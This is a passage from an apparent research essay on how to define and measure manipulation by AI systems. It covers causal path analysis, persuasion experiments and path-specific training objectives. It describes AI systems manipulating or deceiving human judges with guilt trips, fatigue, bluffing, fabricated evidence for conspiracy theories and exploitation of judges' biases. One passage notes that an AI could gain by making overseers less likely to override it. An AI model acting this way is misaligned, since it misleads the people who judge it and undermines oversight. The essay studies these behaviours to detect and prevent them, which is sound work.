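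Only the covertness condition is purely about what happens inside the judge. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, so covertness is greatest when W = 0.

None of the three conditions distinguishes E from F. Suppose the AI sends a clear, accurate report that gives E = 6 and F = 0 to the judge who approves the software at a score of 6. The AI gains by improving the judge's understanding, and the report would be pointless if it couldn't improve it. If the judge takes the report for a routine summary and doesn't realize that the AI is trying to change their mind, then W = 0, all three conditions hold, and the definition classifies a sound report as manipulation. If the AI adds, "I am trying to convince you that this software is safe by explaining the test results," the definition classifies the same report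 as persuasion, although its whole effect runs along the reasons path in both cases.

The definition also fails the fixed-message test, since another AI could have sent the same report by chance. And it covers what Carroll and colleagues call "attempted" manipulation. In their example, a system plans to influence people covertly, using a causal model in which this would work, but real people are immune.

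### Benefit to the AI and a fault in the response

A definition by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, does include conditions on how a message affects the judge. They call an AI's communication manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the AI, and the response results from at least one of these causes:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
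- The person adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person was under pressure, because the AI would impose a cost for not doing what it said.

The benefit condition concerns the path through the judge to the reward, since the AI benefits only if the verdict raises U. The three causes, taken from the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts, concern what happens in the judge. Only the bypassing account requires the effect to follow a path outside E.

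Kenton and colleagues don't require intent. They include the benefit condition to separate manipulation from error. Designers can't eliminate every mistake, but they can control what earns the AI a reward, so it helps to know which problems the reward might be causing.

Carroll and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could include a story that plays on the emotions, a plot twist, or a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief. They would rather flag such cases, even when the influence helps people, than miss harmful ones. Tarsney adds that people may bypass deliberation for good reasons, such as when an AI has proved so trustworthy that they simply take its advice.

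Tarsney also doubts that we can say what benefits an AI. Kenton and colleagues suggest using either its training objective or an objective inferred from how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the training objective too narrow, and thinks inferring an objective brings back most of the difficulties of attributing preferences to an AI.

### Four cases

The two definitions disagree about several simple cases.

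| Case | Carroll and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accidentally misleading text | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the mistake happens to benefit the AI |
| Open guilt trip | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hidden helpful nudge | Manipulation | Not manipulation if it helps the judge to reason |
| Mathematics tutor that earns reward for changing beliefs | Depends on what the student must be aware of | Not manipulation |

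Suppose the AI means to report that the software passed 100 tests but writes 1,000, and the judge is impressed and approves the software. Carroll and colleagues' definition excludes this case because the AI didn't choose the number for its effect and doesn't regularly make such mistakes. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the mistake counts as manipulation because the judge has a false belief and the resulting approval benefits the AI. If the AI had written 10 instead and the judge had rejected the software, the mistake would have counted only as an error. The benefit condition therefore excludes only mistakes that don't benefit the AI. To also exclude mistakes that happen to benefit it, the condition would have to require that the AI sends such messages *because* they benefit it, which is close to requiring intent.

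In the open guilt trip, the AI announces that it is describing the developers' lost weekends to make the judge feel bad about rejecting their work. This isn't manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' characterization, because nothing is covert. Kenton and colleagues list guilt trips as examples of manipulation, which is the more natural verdict. The guilt is a faulty mental state if it is excessive. If some guilt is appropriate, the verdict depends on whether an unpleasant feeling counts as a burden that the AI imposes.

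For the helpful nudge, suppose an AI is rewarded when the judge's verdict is correct. It has learned that judges read the top of a report most closely, so it puts the only failed test first, and the judge doesn't realize why. Carroll and colleagues would count this as manipulation because the AI has an incentive to direct the judge's attention and does so intentionally and covertly. The other definition would not, because although the AI benefits, the judge reasons better than before and faces no pressure. It would count the case as manipulation if the AI had instead set the online form to "reject" by default and relied on the judge not bothering to change it, since inertia bypasses deliberation.

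A tutor earns a reward whenever a student gives up a false belief about mathematics. It picks an exercise that will expose a particular misconception, and the student works through it and sees the mistake. The tutor has an incentive to change the student's beliefs and acts on it intentionally, so under Carroll and colleagues' characterization, whether this is manipulation depends on whether it is covert. The student knows that the tutor is trying to teach mathematics but may not know why it chose this exercise. If influence is covert unless the student understands the method, good teaching that relies on surprise is manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' definition avoids this result because the student's own reasoning produces the change. But it could still apply to a tutor that withholds the next lesson until the student finishes the homework, since that penalizes the student for not doing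 what the tutor said.

### Which objective is the AI pursuing?

The phrase "as if" lets Carroll and colleagues include systems that have no incentive from training, but it threatens to include everything. For any behavior x, we can invent an objective f that gives 1 point for x and 0 for anything else:

$$f(x) = 1, \qquad f(y) = 0 \ \text{ for } y \neq x$$

For any behavior, we can define an objective that rewards exactly that behavior, and a system that behaves that way then acts as if it were pursuing the objective. Even an AI that wrote 1,000 instead of 100 acts as if it had an incentive to write 1,000. Carroll and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest considering only objectives that describe the system's behavior compactly. If stating the objective takes about as long as listing the behavior, the objective explains nothing.

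This rule separates two of their examples. A lookup table that covertly influences everyone it interacts with, in many settings, can be described briefly as acting as if it wanted to influence people. A table that influences one person in one setting and otherwise behaves randomly is probably not manipulative, because the objective would have to single out that one setting. A system that manipulates only rarely can still count as manipulative. Williams and colleagues' models manipulated only the 2% of simulated users who were open to it, but "manipulate those who will fall for it" is also a short description.

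Tarsney makes the opposite objection, that an AI's behavior might fit no coherent set of incentives and still have a consistent effect on people. Suppose an AI flatters some judges, frightens others and occasionally argues against itself, with no discernible pattern, but on average makes judges ten percentage points more likely to approve unsafe software. Under a strict rule about compact objectives, this AI might not count as manipulative. A looser rule would include it, but would also count more accidents as manipulation. Tarsney's definition avoids this tradeoff because it depends only on a statement's effects.

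The two approaches suit different purposes. Whether judges need protection from an AI depends on its effect on them. But if we want to predict what the AI will do with a new judge, a compact objective that explains its past behavior is more useful than a list of past effects.

### When the AI's concepts differ from ours

These definitions assume that we can divide the judge into parts such as beliefs, preferences and moods. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI may divide people differently. They use "ontology" for an account of what objects exist, which determines what can be a node in a causal diagram. Scientific discoveries have changed human ontologies, so an AI's could differ from ours.

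Suppose the AI predicts verdicts from a single internal quantity that rises with the judge's understanding, tiredness and trust in the author. It plans to raise this quantity and has no separate concept of tiredness. Researchers who searched its internal workings for a plan to tire the judge would find nothing, even though it regularly tired judges out. The behavioral test for intent would work better here because it doesn't require finding such a plan.

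The problem is worse if the AI influences a part of the mind that humans have no concept of. In principle, we could still detect that the diagram was incomplete. If we held E, F and W at their reference values and the message still changed the verdict, some other path would have to carry the effect. But we wouldn't know whether this path was a kind of reasoning or bypassed reasoning. The covertness condition would also be trivially met, because nobody can notice an influence they have no concept of.

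Carroll and colleagues mention two encouraging results from research on the inner workings of AI models, in which systems developed concepts that people would recognize. Agents that learned to play capture-the-flag had patterns of internal activity that corresponded to the status of the flag, and a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game learned to represent the board. But a person's preferences may not have a definite state that researchers can check, as a board does. Carroll and colleagues add that translating reliably between two ontologies could take an impractical amount of computation or be impossible.

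The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* finds a similar problem on the human side. It argues that people's goals are partly undetermined, which makes it hard to draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation. A judge may never have considered how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk to hospital records. An AI that raises the question helps form the judge's preference, and there may be no earlier preference to change.

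### Later uses of the axes

In August 2023, Franklin and colleagues used incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques" in the draft EU AI Act. They proposed looking for systems that earn a reward by influencing people in highly covert ways. Carroll and colleagues had made covertness a requirement for manipulation, but Franklin and colleagues treated it as a good proxy that sometimes fails, as with guilt trips. They also wanted the Act to cover changes in preferences, not just behavior, because an AI could change what someone wants long before this affects their decisions.

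*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) keeps incentive and intention as criteria but places them outside the AI. It suggests that we could infer them from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or rely on the system's foreseeable effects, as the law does with negligence. This avoids attributing an objective to the AI. But if those aims are all innocent, only foreseeability covers the unplanned manipulation that Carroll and colleagues wanted to capture.

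Some recent definitions are stricter about what has to be hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines manipulation as covert optimization for an undisclosed objective that the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect. Whether the influence is wrong is a separate question, so harm is again not part of the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also requires the system to steer people covertly towards an objective that is hidden from them. The mathematics tutor isn't manipulative on these definitions, because the student knows the tutor's aim. But they also exclude an AI that openly seeks approval and wins it by subtle flattery.

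Akbulut and colleagues reintroduce harm and distinguish two kinds. They hold that manipulation always involves "process harm", because it undermines people's ability to reason, while "outcome harm" depends on whether it succeeds and leaves people worse off. In their experiments, the frequency of a model's manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behavior changed. Which of two models counts as more manipulative could therefore depend on whether the definition covers attempts, as Carroll and colleagues' does, or requires success.

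## Measuring which path an AI's influence takes

Several accounts of manipulation depend on which path an AI's influence took, and counting its guilt trips or the minds it changes doesn't show this. In the judge's case, we would need to know what effect the forty-page argument would have had through the judge's understanding alone, with mood and awareness as they would have been if the judge had read the bare list of test results instead. No judge is ever in that mixed state, so nobody can observe this effect directly, but researchers can sometimes calculate it from separate experiments.

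In the simplest version of the judge's diagram, they can. Write a for the argument and a\* for the list, as before:

$$P\big(J(E_a, F_{a^*}, W_{a^*}) = \text{agree}\big) = \sum_{e,f,w} P(\text{agree} \mid do(e,f,w))\; P(e \mid do(a))\; P(f,w \mid do(a^*))$$

Researchers would send the argument to one group of judges and measure their understanding, then send the list to another group and measure their mood and awareness. They would also need to know how often judges agree at each combination of understanding, mood and awareness. The calculation assumes the random terms are independent, so it gives the wrong result if, say, experienced judges are both quicker to understand an argument and harder to tire, and nobody has recorded their experience.

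### When no experiment is enough

The calculation works because the paths separate as soon as they leave the message. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains the general rule that each arrow leaving the cause can carry only one value. Here the arrow to E carries the argument, and the arrows to F and W carry the list.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved what happens when the paths separate later. Choose the arrows along which the change may travel. Even unlimited data from every possible experiment can't determine the effect if some variable R, other than the cause itself, meets three conditions:

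- A chosen path runs from the cause to R.
- A chosen path runs from R to the outcome.
- An excluded path also runs from R to the outcome.

If there is no such variable and the random terms are independent, experiments can determine the effect. (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the theorem with an extra "no" that reverses it, although the example they give fits the original.)

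Avin and colleagues illustrate the result with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if it didn't change anyone's use of antibiotics. We would need to include pneumonia's direct effect on survival but exclude its effect through antibiotics, and no experiment can separate the two. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

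A variable like pneumonia is called a "recanting witness" because the calculation requires it to have, at once, the value it would have with the drug and the value it would have without the drug.

### Comprehension as a recanting witness

The judge's comprehension has the same position as pneumonia. A judge who follows the AI's explanation of the tests can assess whether those tests were good enough. The same judge may also start to trust the AI, because it explained something difficult so clearly. Comprehension, C, therefore affects the verdict in two ways:

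- A → C → assessment of the argument → J
- A → C → trust in the AI → J

If only the assessment counts as weighing reasons, C is a recanting witness. A modeler could avoid the problem by counting this kind of trust as part of E, since both paths would then be among the chosen paths. Where we draw the boundary of reasoning therefore affects both how much manipulation we find and whether we can measure it.

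Two invented populations of 90 judges each, adapted from the proof, illustrate the problem. Judges who understand a message find its argument sound and trust the AI, and either reason alone is enough for them to approve the software. Judges who don't understand the message reject the software.

| What the judge would understand | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list | 30 | 0 |
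| Only the argument | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 0 | 30 |
| Neither | 0 | 30 |

In both populations, 30 judges approve after reading the list and 60 after reading the argument. Experiments that set comprehension, assessment or trust from outside would also give the same results in both.

Now let the argument affect only the judges' assessment, while their trust stays as the list would have left it. A judge approves in this case if they would understand at least one of the messages. That covers all 90 judges in the first population but only 60 in the second. Compared with the 30 approvals that the list gets, the effect through assessment is 60 extra approvals in one population and 30 in the other. (The 60 is larger than the argument's total effect of 30, because the judges whom the argument would have confused keep the trust they would have gained from the list.)

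### Assumptions and designs that help

Without further assumptions, these data show only that the effect through assessment is between 30 and 60 extra approvals. An assumption can narrow that range to a single number. If everyone who understands the list would also understand the argument, the first population is impossible and the effect is 30. If understanding one message is independent of understanding the other, 70 judges would understand at least one of them, and the effect is 40. Farquhar and colleagues note that this kind of independence is a fair assumption in a simulated environment. It is a poor assumption for people, since good readers tend to understand both messages.

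Avin and colleagues mention another exception, linear models, in which the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't fit such a model well.

Researchers could also estimate some effects without separating every path. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a model with four paths and one recanting witness. Data can't separate the effects of the two paths through the witness, but they do determine the sum of those effects and the effect of each other path. For the judge, researchers could therefore estimate the argument's total effect through comprehension. They could also estimate the effect of a warm tone that increases trust without improving comprehension. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out assumptions that permit this second estimate when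 the witness is measured. One assumption concerns independence between what would happen under different messages. Researchers can't check it directly because no judge reads both messages for the first time.

A developer can, however, restart each AI judge from exactly the same state, show it the other message and count how many judges would have understood both messages.

With human judges, it is often better to split the message. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that future randomized trials could test, without relying on states that nobody can be in. For our judge, a trial could use four versions of the message, combining the content of either the list or the argument with either a neutral or a soothing tone. If content affects only E and tone affects only F, the four approval rates are the four probabilities in the earlier table,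 which ran from 0.2 to 0.9. The trial would also measure the part of the effect that appears only when reasons and tone act together.

This design can't separate assessment from trust, because both depend on comprehension of the same content. Researchers could tell some judges that the hospital's own engineers wrote the explanation and that the AI merely forwarded it. Understanding the explanation would then increase those judges' trust in the AI less. But the judges might trust the engineers instead, so the researchers would have to measure that too.

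### Counting manipulative cues

In most tests of AI manipulation, researchers count tactics they consider manipulative and check whether people change their minds, but don't try to separate the paths the influence takes. The largest such test is the Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, in which Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

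About a third of the participants read cards that favored one option. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The explicit prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The non-explicit prompt contained only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

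Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under the explicit prompt and 8.8% under the other. But in the policy experiments, the two prompts didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Both were more effective than the cards on most measures. In finance, the explicit prompt was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing views or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more views than the other prompt.

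The policy results leave open whether manipulative cues work, because the explicit prompt could have changed everything else about the conversation too. Suppose its cues moved people 5 points through their feelings, but replaced evidence that would also have moved them 5 points. The two prompts would be equally persuasive even though the influence took different paths.

The results for individual cues have a similar problem. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behavior, while turning people against some group or making them doubt their surroundings correlated with more change in belief. The researchers didn't assign these cues at random, so the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. If so, guilt would correlate with failure even if each appeal helped a little. Akbulut and colleagues also looked at many such correlations without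 correcting for how many there were, so some may be due to chance.

The same cue can influence people through different paths. "You could lose your savings" is an appeal to fear, but it may also be the most important fact about a risky fund. To learn which path its influence takes, researchers could randomly include or omit the sentence while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed, then measure both what people understand about the risk and how anxious they feel.

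Automated benchmarks can test far more conversations, but without a human evaluator. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios each, such as giving consumer advice or emotional support. GPT-4o played the user. A version of GPT-4o also scored 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10 and rated how well the simulated user had resisted.

Across models and types of scenario, more manipulation went with less resistance, with a correlation of about −0.89. Emotional blackmail had the strongest link of any strategy. This looks like the opposite of the DeepMind result, in which appeals to guilt went with less change. The measures differ, but a simpler explanation is that the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance, and seeing more manipulation may have led the judge to score resistance lower. The judge also read the tested model's private reasoning, which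 the user never saw. That reasoning helps detect intent but doesn't show how the model's words affected the user.

### Adding and removing facts

Some experiments vary the amount of evidence in a conversation, which comes closer to testing the reasons path. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from persuasion research did significantly worse than that basic prompt: reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", a technique that campaigners developed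 for long, sympathetic conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% across conditions using models that AI companies had already trained for conversation.

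These figures make it unlikely that the models relied mainly on emotional tactics, but they don't show that people *weighed* the claims. The number of claims describes the message, A, while the reasons path runs through what the reader does with those claims. A long run of statistics can impress someone who checks none of them, as the forty pages of jargon impressed the tired judge. The researchers also randomized the strategy, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also produce a more confident or serious tone.

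Researchers can look for weighing by varying how much people engage with a message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did this with messages that encouraged people to think through an issue in conversation. Neither these nor messages tailored to the individual were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A conversation gives people more chance to think, but it also gives the AI more time and room to make claims, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

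Election experiments also suggest that AI models persuade through facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied AI models that argued for candidates in the US, Canada and Poland. The models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, though some of their factual claims were wrong. According to a Nature Asia (2025) summary of the study, arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But personality can be a good reason to vote for or against someone, so that comparison is as much between kinds of reasons as between paths of influence.

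*Just the facts* reports the clearest test, in which 1,297 people discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4. The AI tried to talk them out of their beliefs under eight sets of conditions. It still succeeded when it told people that it wanted to change their minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

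These conditions supply most of the four-version trial described above. The AI's messages worked when they included evidence, with or without persuasion, but persuasion without evidence had no detectable effect. N-alone, the effect of the rest of the message without new reasons, was therefore close to zero. These results are much better evidence about paths than a correlation between cues and outcomes, because the researchers changed what the AI could say.

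Removing the facts may also have changed a non-reasons path, because an AI that argues at length without offering any evidence may seem evasive, and people may trust it less. The evidence may also have worked partly by making the AI seem knowledgeable, which would make comprehension a recanting witness again.

Researchers can test the role of trust by changing what people believe about the speaker. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no sign that an AI became less persuasive when people were told it was an expert, implying a human, or when it sounded more human. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive about economics when people perceived it as politically biased, although it had the same instructions for persuading them. So trust in the speaker matters, even if replacing one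 trusted speaker with another makes little difference. Perceived bias is also a sensible reason to discount a speaker's evidence, so this result doesn't show that trust works entirely outside the reasons path.

### False claims that look like reasons

If an AI wins agreement by inventing a test result, the judge may still weigh that result carefully. The effect then runs along A → E → J, as it would with a real result. Cave's definition also doesn't count lies as bypassing. So false claims that look factual count as reasons if we only ask which path the influence took, but not on accounts like Mills's or Gorin's, which require the reasons to be good or the influence to track them. Evidence that AI persuades through facts, or through claims that look like facts, is therefore less reassuring than it first seems.

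Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but found that the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

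Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a stronger test. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI, which argued either for or against it. Automated checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation:

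| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people towards a mostly false conclusion about as far as it moved others away from one. In the first, its arguments for the theories also got higher strength ratings, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for its arguments against them. If these people weighed the arguments, that didn't protect them, because they couldn't check the claims during the conversation.

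Requiring accurate claims cut the AI's success in promoting conspiracy theories by more than half and left its success in debunking them about the same. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI didn't try to promote the theory, or even argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. This suggests that false claims did help it persuade, unlike in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, probably because there is true evidence on both sides of most political issues but not much for a false conspiracy theory.

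The AI could still mislead people by arranging true claims to suggest a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". A rule that counts only true claims as reasons would therefore allow some misleading influence, such as when an AI reports only the tests its software passed.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by only 16.1 points with 89% false, so a higher share of false claims didn't guarantee more persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

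After the conversations, another AI spoke to the people who had heard arguments for a theory. It told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Rebutting the claims probably wouldn't have undone the effect if the original AI had worked by putting people in a good mood, so this supports the view that it influenced them through its claims. But learning that the AI had misled them would also reduce people's trust in everything it said. Giving some people only the rebuttal and telling others only that they had been misled would help to separate the two explanations.

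### Persuasion and correctness in debate

Debates between AI systems offer another way to study persuasiveness. Researchers usually know which side is right, so they can separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of correctness. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, exploiting a judge's biases helped the wrong side as well as the right one.

The usual measures could miss it entirely. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that judges convict a suspect 80% of the time when the suspect is guilty and 30% of the time when innocent. Rewriting the accusation raises both figures by 8.6 points, the shift that Liu and colleagues measured:

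| | Original accusation | Rewritten accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions when guilty | 80% | 88.6% |
| Convictions when innocent | 30% | 38.6% |
| Truth-sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct verdicts, if half are guilty | 75% | 75% |

Truth-sensitivity and accuracy stay the same because the extra correct convictions cancel out the extra wrongful ones. A developer can detect the effect only by comparing the two versions of the same accusation. A developer who monitored only the judge's accuracy would see no problem, but the AI would still gain from learning to exploit the bias.

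Greater persuasiveness can sometimes improve accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. A debater with the right answer probably has better evidence to choose from, so greater skill may help that side more.

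This result shows that the judges' verdicts were more accurate, but not which path the debaters' influence took. The honest debater might have given better reasons, or it might only have sounded more consistent, which judges could have used as a cue without following the argument. Researchers could test this by swapping the debaters' evidence while keeping each debater's style of speaking the same. If verdicts followed the evidence, the judges were probably responding to reasons. If verdicts followed the style, the judges' accuracy might fall when an AI learned to sound consistent while arguing for a wrong answer.

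Such tests are easiest to run with AI judges, which developers can restart and question thousands of times. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate affects human judges differently from weaker AI models. So even when researchers have measured exactly which path a debate's influence takes in an AI judge, the same debate may take a different path in a person.

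## Training an AI to ignore some paths

A developer can also build a path condition into training, by rewarding an AI only for the effects that its actions have along acceptable paths. Farquhar and colleagues call such a reward a path-specific objective. (Jessica Taylor had suggested something similar in 2016, mostly for single decisions.)

The usual way to discourage bad influence is to penalize it, which requires someone to say which influence is bad. To reward a recommender system for changing users' political views in the right way, its designers would have to specify which views users should hold. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system no reason to change those views. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate action can easily make it worse. A reward may be hard to write because nobody can rank the outcomes, or because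 ranking them would be unethical. The law can also rule out a reward, as when it bans traders from deliberately moving a price.

This approach lets a designer treat the judge's alarm as delicate without knowing how much alarm would be right. Rewarding good outcomes instead might not be enough. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an AI that correctly valued human welfare could gain by making its overseers less likely to override it, because it could do so without harming anyone.

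### How the incentive disappears

The method has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate part of the world, Z.
2. Choose a default action a\*, which serves as the reference message did earlier.
3. Calculate the reward for each possible action as if Z had followed the course it would have taken after a\*.
4. Train the AI to maximize that reward.

The AI therefore maximizes

$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{a^*}}(u)$$

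This is the utility when the AI takes action a now and follows policy π afterward, while Z behaves as if the AI had taken the default action. The term u again stands for the random terms. Strictly, a path-specific effect also subtracts the utility of the default action, but that amount is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best.

In the world, a directed path may well run from the AI's decision through Z to its utility, which makes an instrumental control incentive possible. The training calculation, however, removes every directed path from the decision to Z by assuming that Z follows its default course whatever the AI does. Training finds the best policy in this edited model, where the AI can't gain utility by changing Z.

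Experiments generally can't determine such effects over several steps because of the recanting-witness problem, although a simulation can under further assumptions. But removing an incentive doesn't require measuring the effect accurately. Even a wrong guess about Z's default course removes the incentive, provided that the guess doesn't depend on what the AI does. The AI then learns to act well in a situation that differs somewhat from the real one.

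### Pushing someone off a path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the route.

An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short way and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is delicate, so the calculation leaves the person on the path even if the agent pushes. The short way stays blocked in that calculation, so the agent's best option is to take the long way and earn 1.

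A penalty of 11 points for pushing would also work, since pushing would then earn 10 − 11 = −1. But we can write that penalty only because everybody knows what is wrong with pushing people into rivers. The example is meant to represent cases where nobody could write the penalty.

The path-specific agent has no reason to keep the person on the path, either. If the person ends up in the river, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43 because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

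They consider this desirable in many cases, since an agent should respond to the world as it is. It is more worrying when the delicate state is somebody's mind. Suppose the judge arrives tired. An AI that gets no reward for tiring the judge can still be rewarded for learning which weak arguments tired judges accept. Susser and colleagues define manipulation partly as exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and an AI can exploit a vulnerability it did not create.

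### Which part of the judge is delicate?

Treating the judge's belief about the software as delicate would leave the AI with no reason to argue well, though this seems a natural choice because Farquhar and colleagues give political beliefs as an example of something delicate. The AI's reward depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends on what the judge believes. If the calculation holds that belief to its default course, every message gets the same reward as the bare list of test results would. The AI then has no reason to argue at all, or to avoid forty pages of jargon.

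Sahbane and colleagues found this problem in practice. In their war game, they cut the path from the sender's choice to the target's decision. A weak sender then had nothing to gain by bluffing, so it retreated honestly. Its average payoff fell only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8. In a second game, the sender saw a number that the target had to guess. The sender usually earned a reward if the target guessed correctly, but one time in ten it could earn more from a particular wrong guess. The sender could earn a reward only by influencing the target, so the path-specific sender learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. The AI in front of the judge has the same problem, because it too can earn a reward only through its influence.

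Sahbane and colleagues did better in the second game with "shielding", which checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects any that deceive. The shielded sender learned to tell the truth. Shielding applies a definition of deception to the whole policy instead of closing a path, so it still allows honest influence. However, it requires a safe policy to start from, and their version checks every possible situation. The second game has only six situations, but a human judge could be in any number of them.

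The designer could instead treat only the judge's mood, fatigue and response to tone, F, as delicate, along with awareness, W, so that the AI gains nothing by hiding its methods. Take the judge who approves the software when E + F is at least 6 and notices nothing. If the default message is the bare list, training calculates each verdict with F = 0:

| Message | E | F | Ordinary training | Path-specific training |
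|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 2 | 0 | Rejected (2) | Rejected (2) |
| Soothing note | 2 | 4 | Approved (6) | Rejected (2) |
| Forty-page argument | 5 | 3 | Approved (8) | Rejected (5) |
| Clear, short report | 6 | 0 | Approved (6) | Approved (6) |
| Clear, exhausting report | 6 | 3 | Approved (9) | Approved (6) |

A reward based on the bypassing account gives the AI an incentive to explain the software better and no incentive to soothe or tire the judge.

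The account also left open whether to count effects that require both reasons and tone, and path-specific training excludes them from the reward. For the judge whose chance of agreeing rose from 0.2 to 0.9, it rewards only the 0.3 that the reasons added alone, and not the 0.2 that appeared only when reasons and tone acted together. If that 0.2 came from a friendly tone that kept the judge reading, training would give the AI no incentive to be friendly, even though friendliness helped the judge to reason.

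### The boundary has to come first

This works only if the designer has separated E from F before training begins. Suppose the judge is impressed by the AI's apparent expertise. If the designer counts that impression as part of E, training rewards the AI for seeming expert. If the designer counts it as part of F, the AI gains nothing by showing expertise it really has. Misplacing something in a philosophical argument leads to a debatable classification, but in training the AI can exploit the mistake.

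Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They say it is hard to know how to divide the world into variables, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what is delicate is "a complicated ethical decision". So a path-specific objective can enforce a boundary between reasons and other influences only after someone has decided where that boundary lies.

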